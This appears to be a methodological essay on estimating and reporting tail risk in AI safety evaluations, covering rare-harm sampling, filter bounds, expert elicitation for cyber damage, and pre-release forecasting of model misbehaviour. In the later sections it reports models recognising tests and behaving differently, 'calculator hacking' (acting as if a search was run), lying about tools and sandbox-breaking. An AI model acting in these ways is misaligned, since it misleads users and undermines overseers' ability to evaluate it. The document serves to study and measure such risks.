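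Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the modified copy gives one half the time. In the ideal case, every harmful answer has a weight of 1/5,000. About 250 of 500 samples from the modified copy are harmful, so their weights add up to about 0.05. Dividing by all 500 samples gives an estimate of about 1 in 10,000. Direct sampling with 500 attempts would find no harmful answer 95% of the time.

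In practice the weights vary, and a few very large ones can dominate the estimate if the modified copy rarely gives a kind of harmful answer that the original gives more often. The sample may also miss that kind of answer altogether. Angell and colleagues therefore search for a copy that keeps the variation in weights low. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

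The comparison is less informative for very rare answers. The benchmark was 10,000 direct samples per query, and if ten of those are harmful, the 95% interval for the harmful-answer rate runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%. Angell and colleagues excluded queries for which direct sampling found no harmful answers. Some of their estimates are far below one in a million, and 10,000 samples per query cannot confirm them.

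Each estimate is a probability for one query, one automated judge of harm and one set of sampling settings. It is not a tail mean, and it is a poor guide to similar queries. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 queries 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. Rewording changed one query's estimated probability from about one in ten million to more than one in four. They then used estimates for 30% of the reworded queries to predict how likely the worst of the rest was to pass various thresholds. The predictions were close, but that result depends on this collection of reworded queries. The method also needs the model's weights, so an outside evaluator with ordinary access cannot use it.

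Eshra and colleagues need only the model's answers. Their method, RareTrap, breaks a small probability into a product of larger ones:

P(severe) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2, given stage 1) × P(stage 3, given stage 2) × …

It starts with 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 100 with the most severe answers. From these it generates 900 new prompts by small random changes, accepting a change only if the answer is still at least as severe as the cutoff. It repeats this until at least a tenth of the answers reach the target severity. Each completed stage contributes a factor of 0.1 to the probability estimate, and the last factor is the share of answers that reach the target.

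For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the target was an answer of at least 20,000 tokens. The three cutoffs were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and 33.5% of the final set reached the target, which gives an estimate of 0.1³ × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. The estimate took 3,700 evaluations, and the same number of direct samples would have produced about one such answer. The staged runs took between 1,900 and 3,700 evaluations. The estimates from as few as 200 evaluations mentioned in the abstract are cases in which at least a tenth of the first 200 prompts already reached the target.

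Eshra and colleagues report probabilities, but their procedure could also estimate both VaR and ES for a joint report. The successive cutoffs estimate VaR at levels 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999. The prompts generated beyond each cutoff are a sample from that tail, so the average severity of their answers estimates ES at the same level. This estimate would need a wider error margin than usual because many of the prompts descend from the same few seeds.

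In the four cases where Eshra and colleagues also sampled directly, their average estimates fell within the 95% intervals from direct sampling. They don't claim the method is accurate for much rarer events, and they warn that ties in the severity score can bias the result. So far they have tested the method only on overlong and repetitive answers. Every estimate depends on their artificial prompt distribution, and using a different one changed some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude.

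### An upper limit for a filtered model

A developer may care more about keeping the tail mean below a limit than about its exact value. Chen and colleagues keep it below a limit by adjusting a filter, without retraining the model. An automated scorer rates each candidate answer, and the filter blocks answers that score above a cutoff. For a sample of prompts, people also rate the same answers, which shows how harmful the answers that pass each cutoff are.

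For each cutoff, Chen and colleagues take the worst human rating among the answers that pass, estimate the ES of this rating across prompts, and add a margin for sampling error to get an upper bound. They choose the loosest cutoff for which this bound and the bounds for all stricter cutoffs are below the limit. An inaccurate automated scorer makes the filter block more good answers, but it doesn't invalidate the result, because the bound uses human ratings.

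Chen and colleagues describe the guarantee as valid for finite samples, but their main theorem holds only as the number of rated prompts grows without limit. The margin in that version is a multiple of the estimated standard error, with the weaknesses described above. Two more cautious versions do hold for finite samples. The simpler one uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits how far the observed distribution can be from the true one at any point. With probability of at least 1 − δ, the gap is no more than

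ε = √(log(2/δ)/(2n)).

The method raises the level of every quantile by ε and uses the maximum possible rating wherever the raised level exceeds 1. For 200 prompts and 95% confidence, ε is 0.096, so the whole worst 5% gets the maximum rating and the bound is useless. The bound starts to fall below the maximum only at about 740 prompts. The other version, based on the Berk–Jones statistic, is tighter in the tail but takes longer to compute.

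No method can remove this difficulty entirely. Suppose a model scores 0 in all 200 runs on a scale from 0 to 100. A model that scores 100 in 1.5% of runs has an ES of 30 at 0.95, yet it would also score 0 in all 200 runs about 5% of the time. Without further assumptions, 200 scores of 0 therefore cannot rule out an ES of 30 with 95% confidence.

Chen and colleagues tested the filter on toxic language from Llama 2 7B, using 10,000 prompts and levels of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. All three versions kept the tail mean within the limit on new prompts, and the version without a finite-sample guarantee blocked the fewest answers. The "human" ratings came from an existing toxicity model, so the experiment did not measure agreement with real people.

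The guarantee assumes that the prompts are independent draws from the same distribution as future ones, and that ratings have a known maximum. It therefore does not cover attackers who adapt to the filter, new kinds of use, or damage with no upper limit. It also does not cover harm that raters fail to recognise, which may be common when the answer is a laboratory protocol, and it counts a refusal as harmless.

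### Sampling error and the wrong reference distribution

All these methods address sampling error, the difference between a sample and the distribution it came from. More runs reduce this error, but not any difference between that distribution and the one of interest.

Suppose skilled attackers send 2% of the queries in an evaluation. One in five of their queries causes a loss of 100, and all other queries cause none. The loss occurs in 0.4% of queries, so ES at 0.95 is 8. After release, skilled attackers send 10% of queries, which raises ES to 40.

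| Queries in the evaluation | ES in the evaluation's distribution | Standard error | ES after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 8 | 8.9 | 40 |
| 20,000 | 8 | 0.9 | 40 |
| 1,000,000 | 8 | 0.1 | 40 |

The larger evaluation is more misleading because its narrow interval makes the wrong answer look certain. With 200 queries, a careful reader would at least see that the figure was uncertain.

If the evaluator recorded who sent each query, later users of the results can give the attackers' queries more weight and recompute ES for a new mix of senders. Chen and colleagues suggest a similar reweighting for their filter. But an evaluation of 200 queries would contain about four from skilled attackers, and the recomputed tail would depend almost entirely on those four. Reweighting also cannot account for a group the evaluation left out, such as attackers who use ten times as much computing time on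 each attempt.

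## Expert estimates of harms that may never be observed

Some tail figures describe uncertainty about harm in the world, such as the damage that AI-assisted cyberattacks will do next year. Test runs alone cannot supply such a figure, because it also depends on how many attackers there are, how often they try, how well victims defend themselves and how much damage a successful attack does. Experts have to estimate much of this.

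*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) describes six steps for turning expert estimates into a distribution of harm. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop summary, counts this work among the few publications that give the field a methodological foundation.

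### From a benchmark score to a distribution of damage

The first step is to choose scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a means of attack. The lists in the methodology paper allow 560 combinations. The cyber study covers nine of them, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states.

The second step is to break each scenario into a sequence of events. Expected annual damage is then the number of attackers, times the attempts each makes in a year, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the damage from a success. The chance of success is also a product, because the attacker has to get through every stage of the attack.

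In the third step, the modellers estimate each input for a world without useful AI. The next table shows some of these baseline figures for ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies.

| Input | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups making such attacks | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 25% | 60% | 90% |
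| Chance of then running malicious code | 20% | 50% | 90% |

Some of these figures are rough. The 200 attempts are a compromise between 150, 350 and 400. A ten-person group seems to have time for 150, the 350 comes from past successes, and 400 would bring in a ransom about once a month.

The fourth step links the inputs to something measurable about AI models. The cyber study uses two benchmarks of 40 tasks each, Cybench (hacking puzzles) and BountyBench (real software vulnerabilities).

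Experts then estimate each input for an imaginary model that can reliably solve tasks up to a given difficulty and no further. For each input they give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the range contains the truth. They discuss the answers as a group and revise them privately. An earlier study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), did this for a single input, the chance that criminals succeed in developing and deploying malware. The full method takes much more work, with 50 sets of estimates from each expert for the ransomware scenario alone. Nine of the 43 experts approached agreed to take part. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues used a language model to play five different cybersecurity experts.

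In the last step, a computer simulation fits a curve to each answer, picks an expert at random, draws a value for every input from that expert's curves, and multiplies the values. Many repetitions give a distribution of annual damage.

### What the published distributions leave out

The cyber study mainly reports means and interquartile ranges (the middle half of the simulated results), along with plots of the distributions. In the ransomware scenario, the human experts' mean lies above the interquartile range, so more than three quarters of the simulated results are below the mean. The human panel's estimate of the increase in damage due to AI is in some places more than ten times the language model's.

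A mean and an interquartile range only loosely constrain the far tail. Suppose damage cannot be negative, its mean is 10, and its interquartile range runs from 1 to 8. Then ES at level 0.75 must be between 23 and 38, but ES at level 0.95 could be anywhere from 23 to about 158.

A more basic problem is that the simulated distribution describes *expected* annual damage. Each draw represents an expert's uncertainty about an average, and the simulation leaves out the variation in damage from year to year. Suppose everyone agrees that each year there is a 1% chance of an attack costing $10 billion, and no damage otherwise. Expected damage is then $100 million, so the simulation would give a VaR and an ES of $100 million at level 0.95. For the damage itself, VaR is 0 and ES is $2 billion. According to the methodology's abstract, the method enables claims of the form "X% probability of more than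 $Y in annual damage", but such claims would require a second layer of simulation for the year-to-year variation. Murray and colleagues list this layer as a possible extension. They also say that their method probably underestimates total risk when damage has a fat tail, and recommend modelling tail risks separately.

The ES also depends on the choice of curve. The simulation uses a PERT distribution, which has a fixed maximum, for attackers, attempts and dollars. A PERT curve with a minimum of 0, a most likely value of 10 and a 95% quantile of 40 has a maximum of about 69 and an ES of about 46. A power law with the same 95% quantile and a tail index of 1.5 has an ES of 120. If an expert gives only a range and a best guess, we can't tell from those answers which curve is closer to the truth.

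The tail can change the direction of a result. In two of the nine scenarios, expected damage fell when attackers gained access to the best AI of late 2025. Murray and colleagues give two reasons. The language model predicted that AI tools of that time would hinder skilled attackers, and its ranges were narrower and more symmetric than the baseline's. Such ranges cut off the long upper tail, which lowers the mean even if nothing else changes.

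### Asking for a quantile and a tail mean together

An interviewer would need two more questions to get an expert's view of the tail directly. The first is, "What amount is next year's damage only 5% likely to exceed?" The answer is VaR at level 0.95. The second is, "If you learned that damage had exceeded that amount, what would you expect it to be on average?" For a continuous distribution, the answer is ES.

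Catastrophes often concentrate probability on a few damage values, and the average damage above VaR can then overstate ES, as it does for pass-or-fail results. An expert who sees a 2% chance of a $50 billion disaster, and no damage otherwise, would give that average as $50 billion, but ES is $20 billion. The interviewer should therefore also ask how likely damage is to exceed the reported VaR, and use the formula for ties.

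Experts asked for ES may also report the most likely damage beyond VaR instead of the average. Murray and colleagues cite research showing that people tend to report the most likely value when asked for a typical one. In a tail that thins out steadily, the most likely value is right at the threshold, so these experts will report an ES barely above VaR. It may be safer to ask how likely damage is to exceed each of several larger amounts and compute the average from those answers.

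The answers then have to pass some checks. ES must be at least as large as VaR, and neither may fall as the level rises. These conditions are necessary but not sufficient. Consider an expert who gives these figures, in billions of dollars:

| Level | VaR | ES |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 20 | 120 |

The four values pass both simple checks, but no distribution has all four. The worst 1% of cases contribute 0.01 × 120 = 1.2 to expected damage, while the worst 10%, which include them, contribute only 0.1 × 10 = 1.0. Damage in the cases between the two levels must be between 2 and 20, so if the other three answers are right, ES at level 0.90 must be between 13.8 and 30.

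The expert's mean gives another check. If damage cannot be negative, ES at level 0.95 is at most 20 times expected damage.

It also helps to translate an expert's answers into a concrete claim. A VaR of 10 and an ES of 30 fit a power law with a tail index of 1.5, which gives damage about a 1 in 630 chance of exceeding 100. An expert who finds that absurd should revise one of the two figures.

### Combining experts who disagree

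The method used to combine several experts' estimates can matter more than any single estimate. Suppose two experts agree that annual damage will be $1 billion, $10 billion or $100 billion. Expert 1 gives these amounts probabilities of 96%, 3.9% and 0.1%, while Expert 2 gives them 70%, 22% and 8%.

| | Chance of $100 billion | VaR at 0.95 ($ billion) | ES at 0.95 ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.1% | 1 | 10 |
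| Expert 2 | 8% | 100 | 100 |
| Mixture | 4.05% | 10 | 82.9 |
| Average of quantiles | 0.1% | 50.5 | 55 |
| Logarithmic pool | 1.0% | 10 | 27.5 |

The mixture averages the two experts' probabilities for each amount. The simulation in the six-step method does this by picking an expert at random. Because ES is concave, the mixture's ES is never below the average of the experts' separate ES figures, which is 55 here.

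Averaging quantiles means averaging the two experts' figures at every probability level. The resulting ES is always the plain average of the experts' separate ES figures, because ES is an average of quantiles. Righi and Targino (2026), in *Robust risk measures*, prove both relationships for a wider family of tail measures. The mixture and the averaged distribution have the same mean, $6.2 billion, but different shapes. In the averaged distribution, the chance of a $100 billion loss is only 0.1%, although one expert put it at 8%.

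The logarithmic pool multiplies the experts' probabilities for each amount, takes the square root, and rescales the results to add up to 1. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that this method gives a lot of weight to an expert's judgment that something is very unlikely. If Expert 1 had given the $100 billion loss a probability of zero, the pooled probability would be zero whatever probability Expert 2 gave it.

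Research on forecasting does not settle whether it is better to average probabilities or quantiles. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review, quotes the view that averaging probabilities is "hard to beat in practice", but also reports that averaging quantiles can give sharper and better calibrated forecasts. *Forecast combinations* (2022) cites a study in which averaging quantiles did better when the individual forecasts had large biases. These comparisons require known outcomes, so they are weak evidence about which method is better for catastrophes. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) gives an example in which averaging quantiles makes both tails thinner than the original forecasts' tails. Thinner tails may help when the forecasts are too wide, but they are risky when the purpose is to estimate the tail.

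For catastrophic harm, the mixture seems the better default because it keeps a minority's warning in the result. Its drawback is that the pooled tail can depend almost entirely on one person, which readers can see only if they have the individual figures. Tselishchev proves that the worst 5% of a mixture can always be split into a tail from each expert, with tail shares that average 5%. Here the split is the worst 0.4% of Expert 1's distribution and the worst 9.6% of Expert 2's, so Expert 2 supplies 96% of the pooled tail. On a panel of nine, with eight people who agree with Expert 1 and one who agrees with Expert 2, the mixture's ES is $27.6 billion, compared with $10 billion without the dissenter.

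### When no outcome arrives

A joint score requires observed outcomes, so a forecast that understates the tail can keep the better score until a bad outcome occurs, as with Model A. For a catastrophe, that may take decades. Suppose each year has a 1% chance of $100 billion in damage, and damage is otherwise $1 billion. At level 0.95, VaR is $1 billion and ES is $20.8 billion. A rival forecaster who believes the chance is only 0.2% reports the same VaR but an ES of $4.96 billion.

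Under the log score, the honest forecaster does 1.28 points worse than the rival in each year without a catastrophe and about 303 points better in a year with one, for an average advantage of 1.76 points a year. But there is a 61% chance of no catastrophe in 50 years, which would leave the rival 64 points ahead. If the harm is extreme enough, the catastrophe that would put the honest forecaster ahead could also end the scoring.

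Even a year with a large loss may not show whether a forecast about AI was accurate, because such forecasts are often about the *extra* damage due to AI, and nobody observes the same year without it. Murray and colleagues point out that AI capabilities and attack statistics are both changing quickly, which makes it hard to attribute a trend in one to the other.

Evaluators can instead score experts on related questions that will have answers soon. Murray and colleagues want to register predictions in advance for studies that measure how much AI helps people with cyberattack tasks, which they expect to be the least noisy check available. One of their models also predicts that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, double-extortion ransomware (attacks that both steal and encrypt data) will rise enough for security firms to notice. They have not yet reported results from either check.

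Near-term questions are most useful when they also involve forecasting tails. For example, an expert could forecast VaR and ES for the cost of individual ransomware incidents next year. These incidents are common enough for a joint score to be useful. An expert who scores well has shown some skill at forecasting tails, but the cost of ransomware at small companies may be a poor guide to the cost of a sabotaged power grid.

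The language-model estimators passed a test with known answers, in which they judged from task descriptions how long Cybench tasks had taken the fastest human teams. In the ransomware scenario, however, their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower than the human experts'. Their success on the test doesn't establish whose estimates are closer to the truth, because skill at estimating task times may not carry over to scenarios like this one.

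Another substitute is to score forecasts of the model's intermediate steps. Attackers try to break into networks all the time, so a forecast of how often they succeed can be checked against many outcomes even if a catastrophic attack never happens. With squared error as the score, experts would do best in expectation by reporting the probability they believe for each step. Murray and colleagues suggest that security firms and large technology companies could observe changes in the success rate of particular steps, although public data on failed attacks are scarce, according to the cyber study.

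So far the evidence for checking steps is a small experiment. Murray and colleagues changed three of the twelve probabilities in a scenario, rewrote the justifications to match, and warned a cybersecurity expert that some values might be false. The expert objected to all three. They had raised the chance of running malicious code from 50% to 85%, for example, and the expert proposed 60%. This suggests that experts catch large errors in individual steps, at least when they are looking for them.

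Small errors in the estimated probability of each step can compound into a large error in the total. If an attack has eight steps and each estimate is 10% too low, their product is 57% too low. People also already agree more about the steps than about other parts of the risk model. In the ransomware scenario, the language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, and the human experts disagreed with one another much more about quantities than about probabilities. Murray and colleagues single out damage per attack as likely to have a fat tail, but it is not one of the steps, so checking the step estimates would not test it.

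Peer-based scoring needs no outcomes, because it compares experts with one another. In its simplest form, an expert's score depends on how close their answer is to the rest of the panel's. This rewards experts for predicting their colleagues' answers instead of estimating the harm. If Expert 2 knew that everyone else on the panel agreed with Expert 1, Expert 2 would score best by reporting an ES of $10 billion, and the panel would lose its only warning. More elaborate schemes also ask experts to predict their colleagues' answers, and reward answers that turn out to be more common than the panel predicted. These schemes can give honest answers the best expected score, but only under strong assumptions about how the experts' information is related, and a lone expert with a well-founded worry is a hard case for them.

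The cyber study measured something related, though it did not use the result to reward anyone. For each human expert, Murray and colleagues calculated the correlation between the width of the expert's ranges and the distance of their best guesses from the group's average. A high correlation means the expert is less confident when others disagree. The correlation averaged 0.38 and ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, so some experts hardly adjusted their confidence at all. This is useful for deciding whose ranges to question in the group discussion, but it is not evidence of accuracy because, as Murray and colleagues note, all the experts could be far from the true value.

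## What developers report and forecast now

AI developers mostly report success rates, best results and maxima from dangerous-capability tests. OpenAI has also scored its forecasts of a model's behaviour against what happened after release, but those forecasts cover how often the model misbehaves, not the tail of what it can do.

### Summaries in recent system cards

The table shows published results for three models released in 2026.

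| Subject | Model | Result | Kind of summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding software flaws | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known vulnerabilities | Success rate |
| Reverse engineering | GPT-6 Astra | Solved 88.0% of tasks on the first attempt, 99.2% within four | Best of k |
| Biology | Claude Mythos 5.2 | No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility | Maximum |
| General capability | Claude Opus 5 | Index of 162.1 | Point estimate |

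Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports the vulnerability figure and compares it with 81.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 with safeguards disabled. With 1,829 vulnerabilities, the sampling error on each rate is less than two percentage points. A success rate is the right summary for a pass-or-fail test, but this rate gives a minor flaw the same weight as one that exposes a whole network.

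GPT-6 Astra is the first model that OpenAI (2026) places at the Critical level of cybersecurity capability in its own safety framework. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports the model's results on SRE-Bench, a reverse-engineering test in which a model must work out what a program does without its source code. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 55.9% of the tasks on the first attempt and 68.7% within four. If all the tasks were equally hard for it, four independent attempts would have solved 96%. So most of its failures were on tasks that it failed all four times, which a single-attempt rate would not show.

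*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, on the blog thezvi, quotes Anthropic's account of a biology exercise in which teams used the model on research problems and graders rated their reports. The reported result is the maximum across teams. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. A maximum tends to rise with the number of teams, so the result means little without that number. The post also raises the question of what score would have crossed Anthropic's next biology threshold.

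*Claude Opus 5*, by thezvi, describes the autonomy tests as fully saturated, meaning that models score too close to the top for the tests to distinguish them, and says that Anthropic now relies on judgement. The review of Mythos 5.2 cites an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that AI speeds up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and potentially up to 3. An upper figure like this can be scored as a quantile against later evidence only if it comes with a probability.

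Test settings also differ within a single card. In an August update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it runs safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings, which most users get, and capability tests at maximum reasoning effort "to get an upper bound of capabilities". Both choices are sensible for their purposes, but they give different reference distributions. An attacker may get lucky or make more attempts, so an average at maximum effort is not a true upper bound.

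None of these results is a tail mean. No published dangerous-capability report appears to score VaR and ES jointly, so for now the joint scores are borrowed from finance.

### Forecasting misbehaviour by simulating deployment

The closest existing practice comes from a study that OpenAI released in June 2026, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take real conversations between users and an older model, remove the older model's last reply, and have the new model write a replacement. An automated grader checks each new reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of replies that show a given kind is the forecast of its rate after release. Once the new model is in use, the same grader checks a sample of its real replies.

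Eleven of the categories are harmful content or unsafe responses to vulnerable users, such as help with violent crime or encouragement of delusions. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's output.

Models often recognise tests and may then behave differently, which is one reason to use real conversations. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts, it labelled 99–100% of those from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2's outputs expressed suspicion of being tested more often than those of earlier Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

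The main test was on GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts on 6 March 2026, before its release. After the release they improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before they first looked at the outcomes. The new forecasts were therefore outcome-blinded, but not made entirely before release. The outcomes came from about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations between 12 and 26 March.

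Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. In one, each rate stays where it was for the previous model, GPT-5.2. The other uses OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. For each category, they fitted a line on a log scale relating earlier models' results on these prompts to those models' rates in real use, then used the line to predict GPT-5.4's rate. This second forecast covers only nine categories.

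### Results against the two baselines

The next table shows how many categories the simulation won at each stage, with the p-value for the average difference in score. A low p-value favours the simulation.

| Stage | Against previous rates | p-value | Against Challenging Prompts | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of 6 March | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| Forecasts of 20 April | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
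| After corrections | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

After seeing the outcomes, Williams and colleagues found two errors in the baselines. A coding mistake had made the Challenging Prompts forecasts look worse than they were. They had also miscopied one previous rate as 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7. Correcting that rate accounts for the entire shift in the average difference from previous rates, from slightly favouring the simulation to slightly favouring the baseline.

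The corrected result against Challenging Prompts is still significant at the usual 5% level, but Williams and colleagues say it should not count as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. The evidence is also thin. Their test reverses the signs of the nine categories' differences in every possible combination and counts how often the average is at least as favourable as the real one. This was true of 24 of the 512 combinations, or 4.7%.

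The simulation looks better on the categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Its forecast was closer than the previous rate in 8 of 11 such categories, and closer than Challenging Prompts in 4 of 4. Over three releases, it also correctly predicted the direction of 12 of 13 such changes, compared with 7 for Challenging Prompts. These changes matter most to a developer, but nobody knows in advance which rates will change, and choosing the categories this way guarantees that a forecast of no change is always wrong by a factor of at least 1.5.

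In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues report a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the releases studied, and a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates on a log scale. Neither figure shows that the simulation adds much. For the 20 GPT-5.4 rates, the correlation works out at about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 when the previous rates are used as the forecast, and the median error is about a factor of 1.5 for both. Some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, so any forecast based on the old rates will correlate well with the new ones.

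The largest miss was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 replies and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. The previous model's rate was 11.0, so the simulation predicted a large fall, but the rate tripled.

To find the cause of the forecast errors, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on its own past conversations and compared the results with its real replies. Because the conversations were the same, any gap must come from the simulated environment and not from a change in what users ask. This gap explained most of the largest errors. They estimate that with a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They attribute much of the gap to a sampling system that differed from the one in real use, and say they have since fixed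 it. Forecasts for later models will show whether the fix works.

### Why the study uses two measures of error

For the formal tests, Williams and colleagues scored each forecast with the binomial negative log-likelihood. If K out of N replies show the behaviour, a forecast rate of p receives a penalty of

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N.

This score is strictly consistent for the rate, so a forecaster who is unsure of the rate gets the best expected score by reporting the mean of the rates they consider possible.

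They mostly described the results using the factor by which the forecast and the actual rate differ, because they care more about large multiplicative errors than absolute ones and a factor is easier to understand. But they consider the factor poorly suited to statistical testing, whereas the likelihood suits data that are counts of replies. The factor is also undefined when a count is zero, so they add half an occurrence to each count and one reply to each total. The factor's logarithm is the absolute log error, so using it as a score would reward forecasters for reporting the median of their beliefs instead of the mean.

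The two measures can differ sharply on which errors are worst. In the next table, rates are per 100,000 replies, and the extra penalty is a forecast's total penalty over 100,000 replies minus that of a perfect forecast.

| Behaviour | Previous rate | Forecast | Actual rate | Forecast wrong by a factor of | Extra penalty, forecast | Extra penalty, previous rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 105 | 5 |
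| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04 | 0.2 | 98 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 73 | 17 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3.8 |

The 2.5-fold error on fabricated facts worsens the overall result more than the 21-fold error on calculator hacking, because fabricated facts are nine times as common. Without fabricated facts, the simulation would have been more accurate on average than the previous rates. Extremism hardly affects the result, although its forecast was too low by a factor of 3.5.

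Averaging this score over categories therefore gives most of the weight to common behaviours, which are rarely the most dangerous. An evaluator could correct for this by dividing the penalty for each category by the category's previous rate. The honest forecast would still have the lowest expected penalty, because the weights are fixed before the outcomes are known.

### Rare behaviours and severe ones

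OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. On a service that answered a billion messages a day, a behaviour at that rate would occur 5,000 times a day.

The floor is higher for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had thought to track. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind at a rate above about 1 in 35,000. They assumed that their audit would notice any new kind appearing at least ten times in the sample of 700,000. A behaviour at exactly the threshold rate would appear 20 times on average, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. Allowing for up to ten new kinds brings the total chance of a miss to 5%. The audit found none, but the 5% depends on the assumption about what the audit would notice. The main evidence for that assumption is that a retrospective audit caught calculator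 hacking, which was fairly common when it first appeared in GPT-5.1.

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a simulation of one million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million. They suggest oversampling risky conversations, much as Angell and colleagues oversample harmful answers. They add that even this would miss dangers that arise only when a new model gains abilities or tools that old conversations do not involve.

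Simulating more conversations would not turn these rates into tail measures. The rates count only whether a reply shows the misbehaviour, so useless advice on violent crime counts as much as advice that makes an attack possible. The conversations also come from ordinary ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data, and exclude business customers and developers who use the API. The rates do not measure a skilled attacker's best result after a hundred attempts, which has a different reference distribution.

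Dangerous-capability evaluators can copy the procedure. Williams and colleagues fixed the forecasts, the score and the baselines in advance, used the same grader before and after release, and published the comparison even though it did not support their first hypothesis. Outsiders can copy some of this too. When Williams and colleagues replaced OpenAI's private data with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

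### What reporting standards ask for

STREAM, the standard that McCaslin and colleagues propose for chemical and biological evaluations, calls for the summary statistics that best represent a model's performance. McCaslin and colleagues expect these to be the mean and the maximum in most cases. They give extra weight to the maximum for dangerous capabilities, since one dangerous answer may be enough to cause harm. For full credit, a developer must briefly justify the choice of statistics. STREAM encourages a plot of the full distribution of results but does not require one, and it does not mention tail means.

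STREAM also asks for a measure of uncertainty, such as a confidence interval, and for the number of runs, which readers need to interpret a maximum. In one of its invented examples, a model averages 47.3% over ten runs with a standard deviation of 8.2 points, and its best run scores 68.8%. If scores with that mean and spread followed a normal distribution, the best of ten runs would average about 60% and the best of 100 about 68%. More runs would therefore make the same model's maximum look more dangerous. If the number of runs is stated, others can forecast and score the maximum as the best of k attempts.

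STREAM's checklist also covers whether a report states which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out. This is the information thezvi wanted about the biology threshold.

Companies can sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the Code accepts qualitative or quantitative risk estimates in the form of a risk score, a risk matrix, a probability distribution or another adequate format. Its examples include a score of "moderate" or "critical", a matrix entry that combines "unlikely" with "high" impact, and a range of probabilities paired with a range of damage in euros.

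A developer could satisfy these rules by reporting VaR and ES, but none of the listed formats requires them. The formats also differ greatly in how well later events can test them. No outcome could show that "unlikely" was wrong unless the developer had said what probability the word meant. Even a numerical matrix entry can be consistent with a wide range of ES values. Suppose a developer reports a 1–5% chance of €1–10 billion in damage, and no damage otherwise. At level 0.95, VaR is 0, but ES could be anywhere from €0.2 billion to €10 billion.

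Readers could calculate both VaR and ES from a full probability distribution, but they would need the actual figures and not just a plot. In an April 2026 review, Ziosi and colleagues found no specific guidance on how to present estimates so that they are useful for decisions and still convey uncertainty and the many ways harm could occur. They warn that a single score can create false precision, and note that established risk management does not require a single value. Reporting VaR and ES together is consistent with this, but two numbers can also create false precision if they are reported without intervals.

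### Risk tolerances without probabilities

A tail estimate is most useful when a developer has said how much risk it will accept. Other industries state this limit as a number. Ziosi and colleagues cite an American aviation rule that failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per year at a plant is unacceptable. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, which trigger safeguards once a model can do certain things. These thresholds do not specify how likely harm is. Ziosi and colleagues add that companies often omit the safety margins that the EU Code requires for uncertain assessments.

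*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades the published safety frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median overall score was 18%. The highest scores for defining a risk tolerance were Meta's 22%, OpenAI's 16% and xAI's 13%. The grades involve judgement and cover written commitments as of December 2025, so a company may do more in practice than its framework requires.

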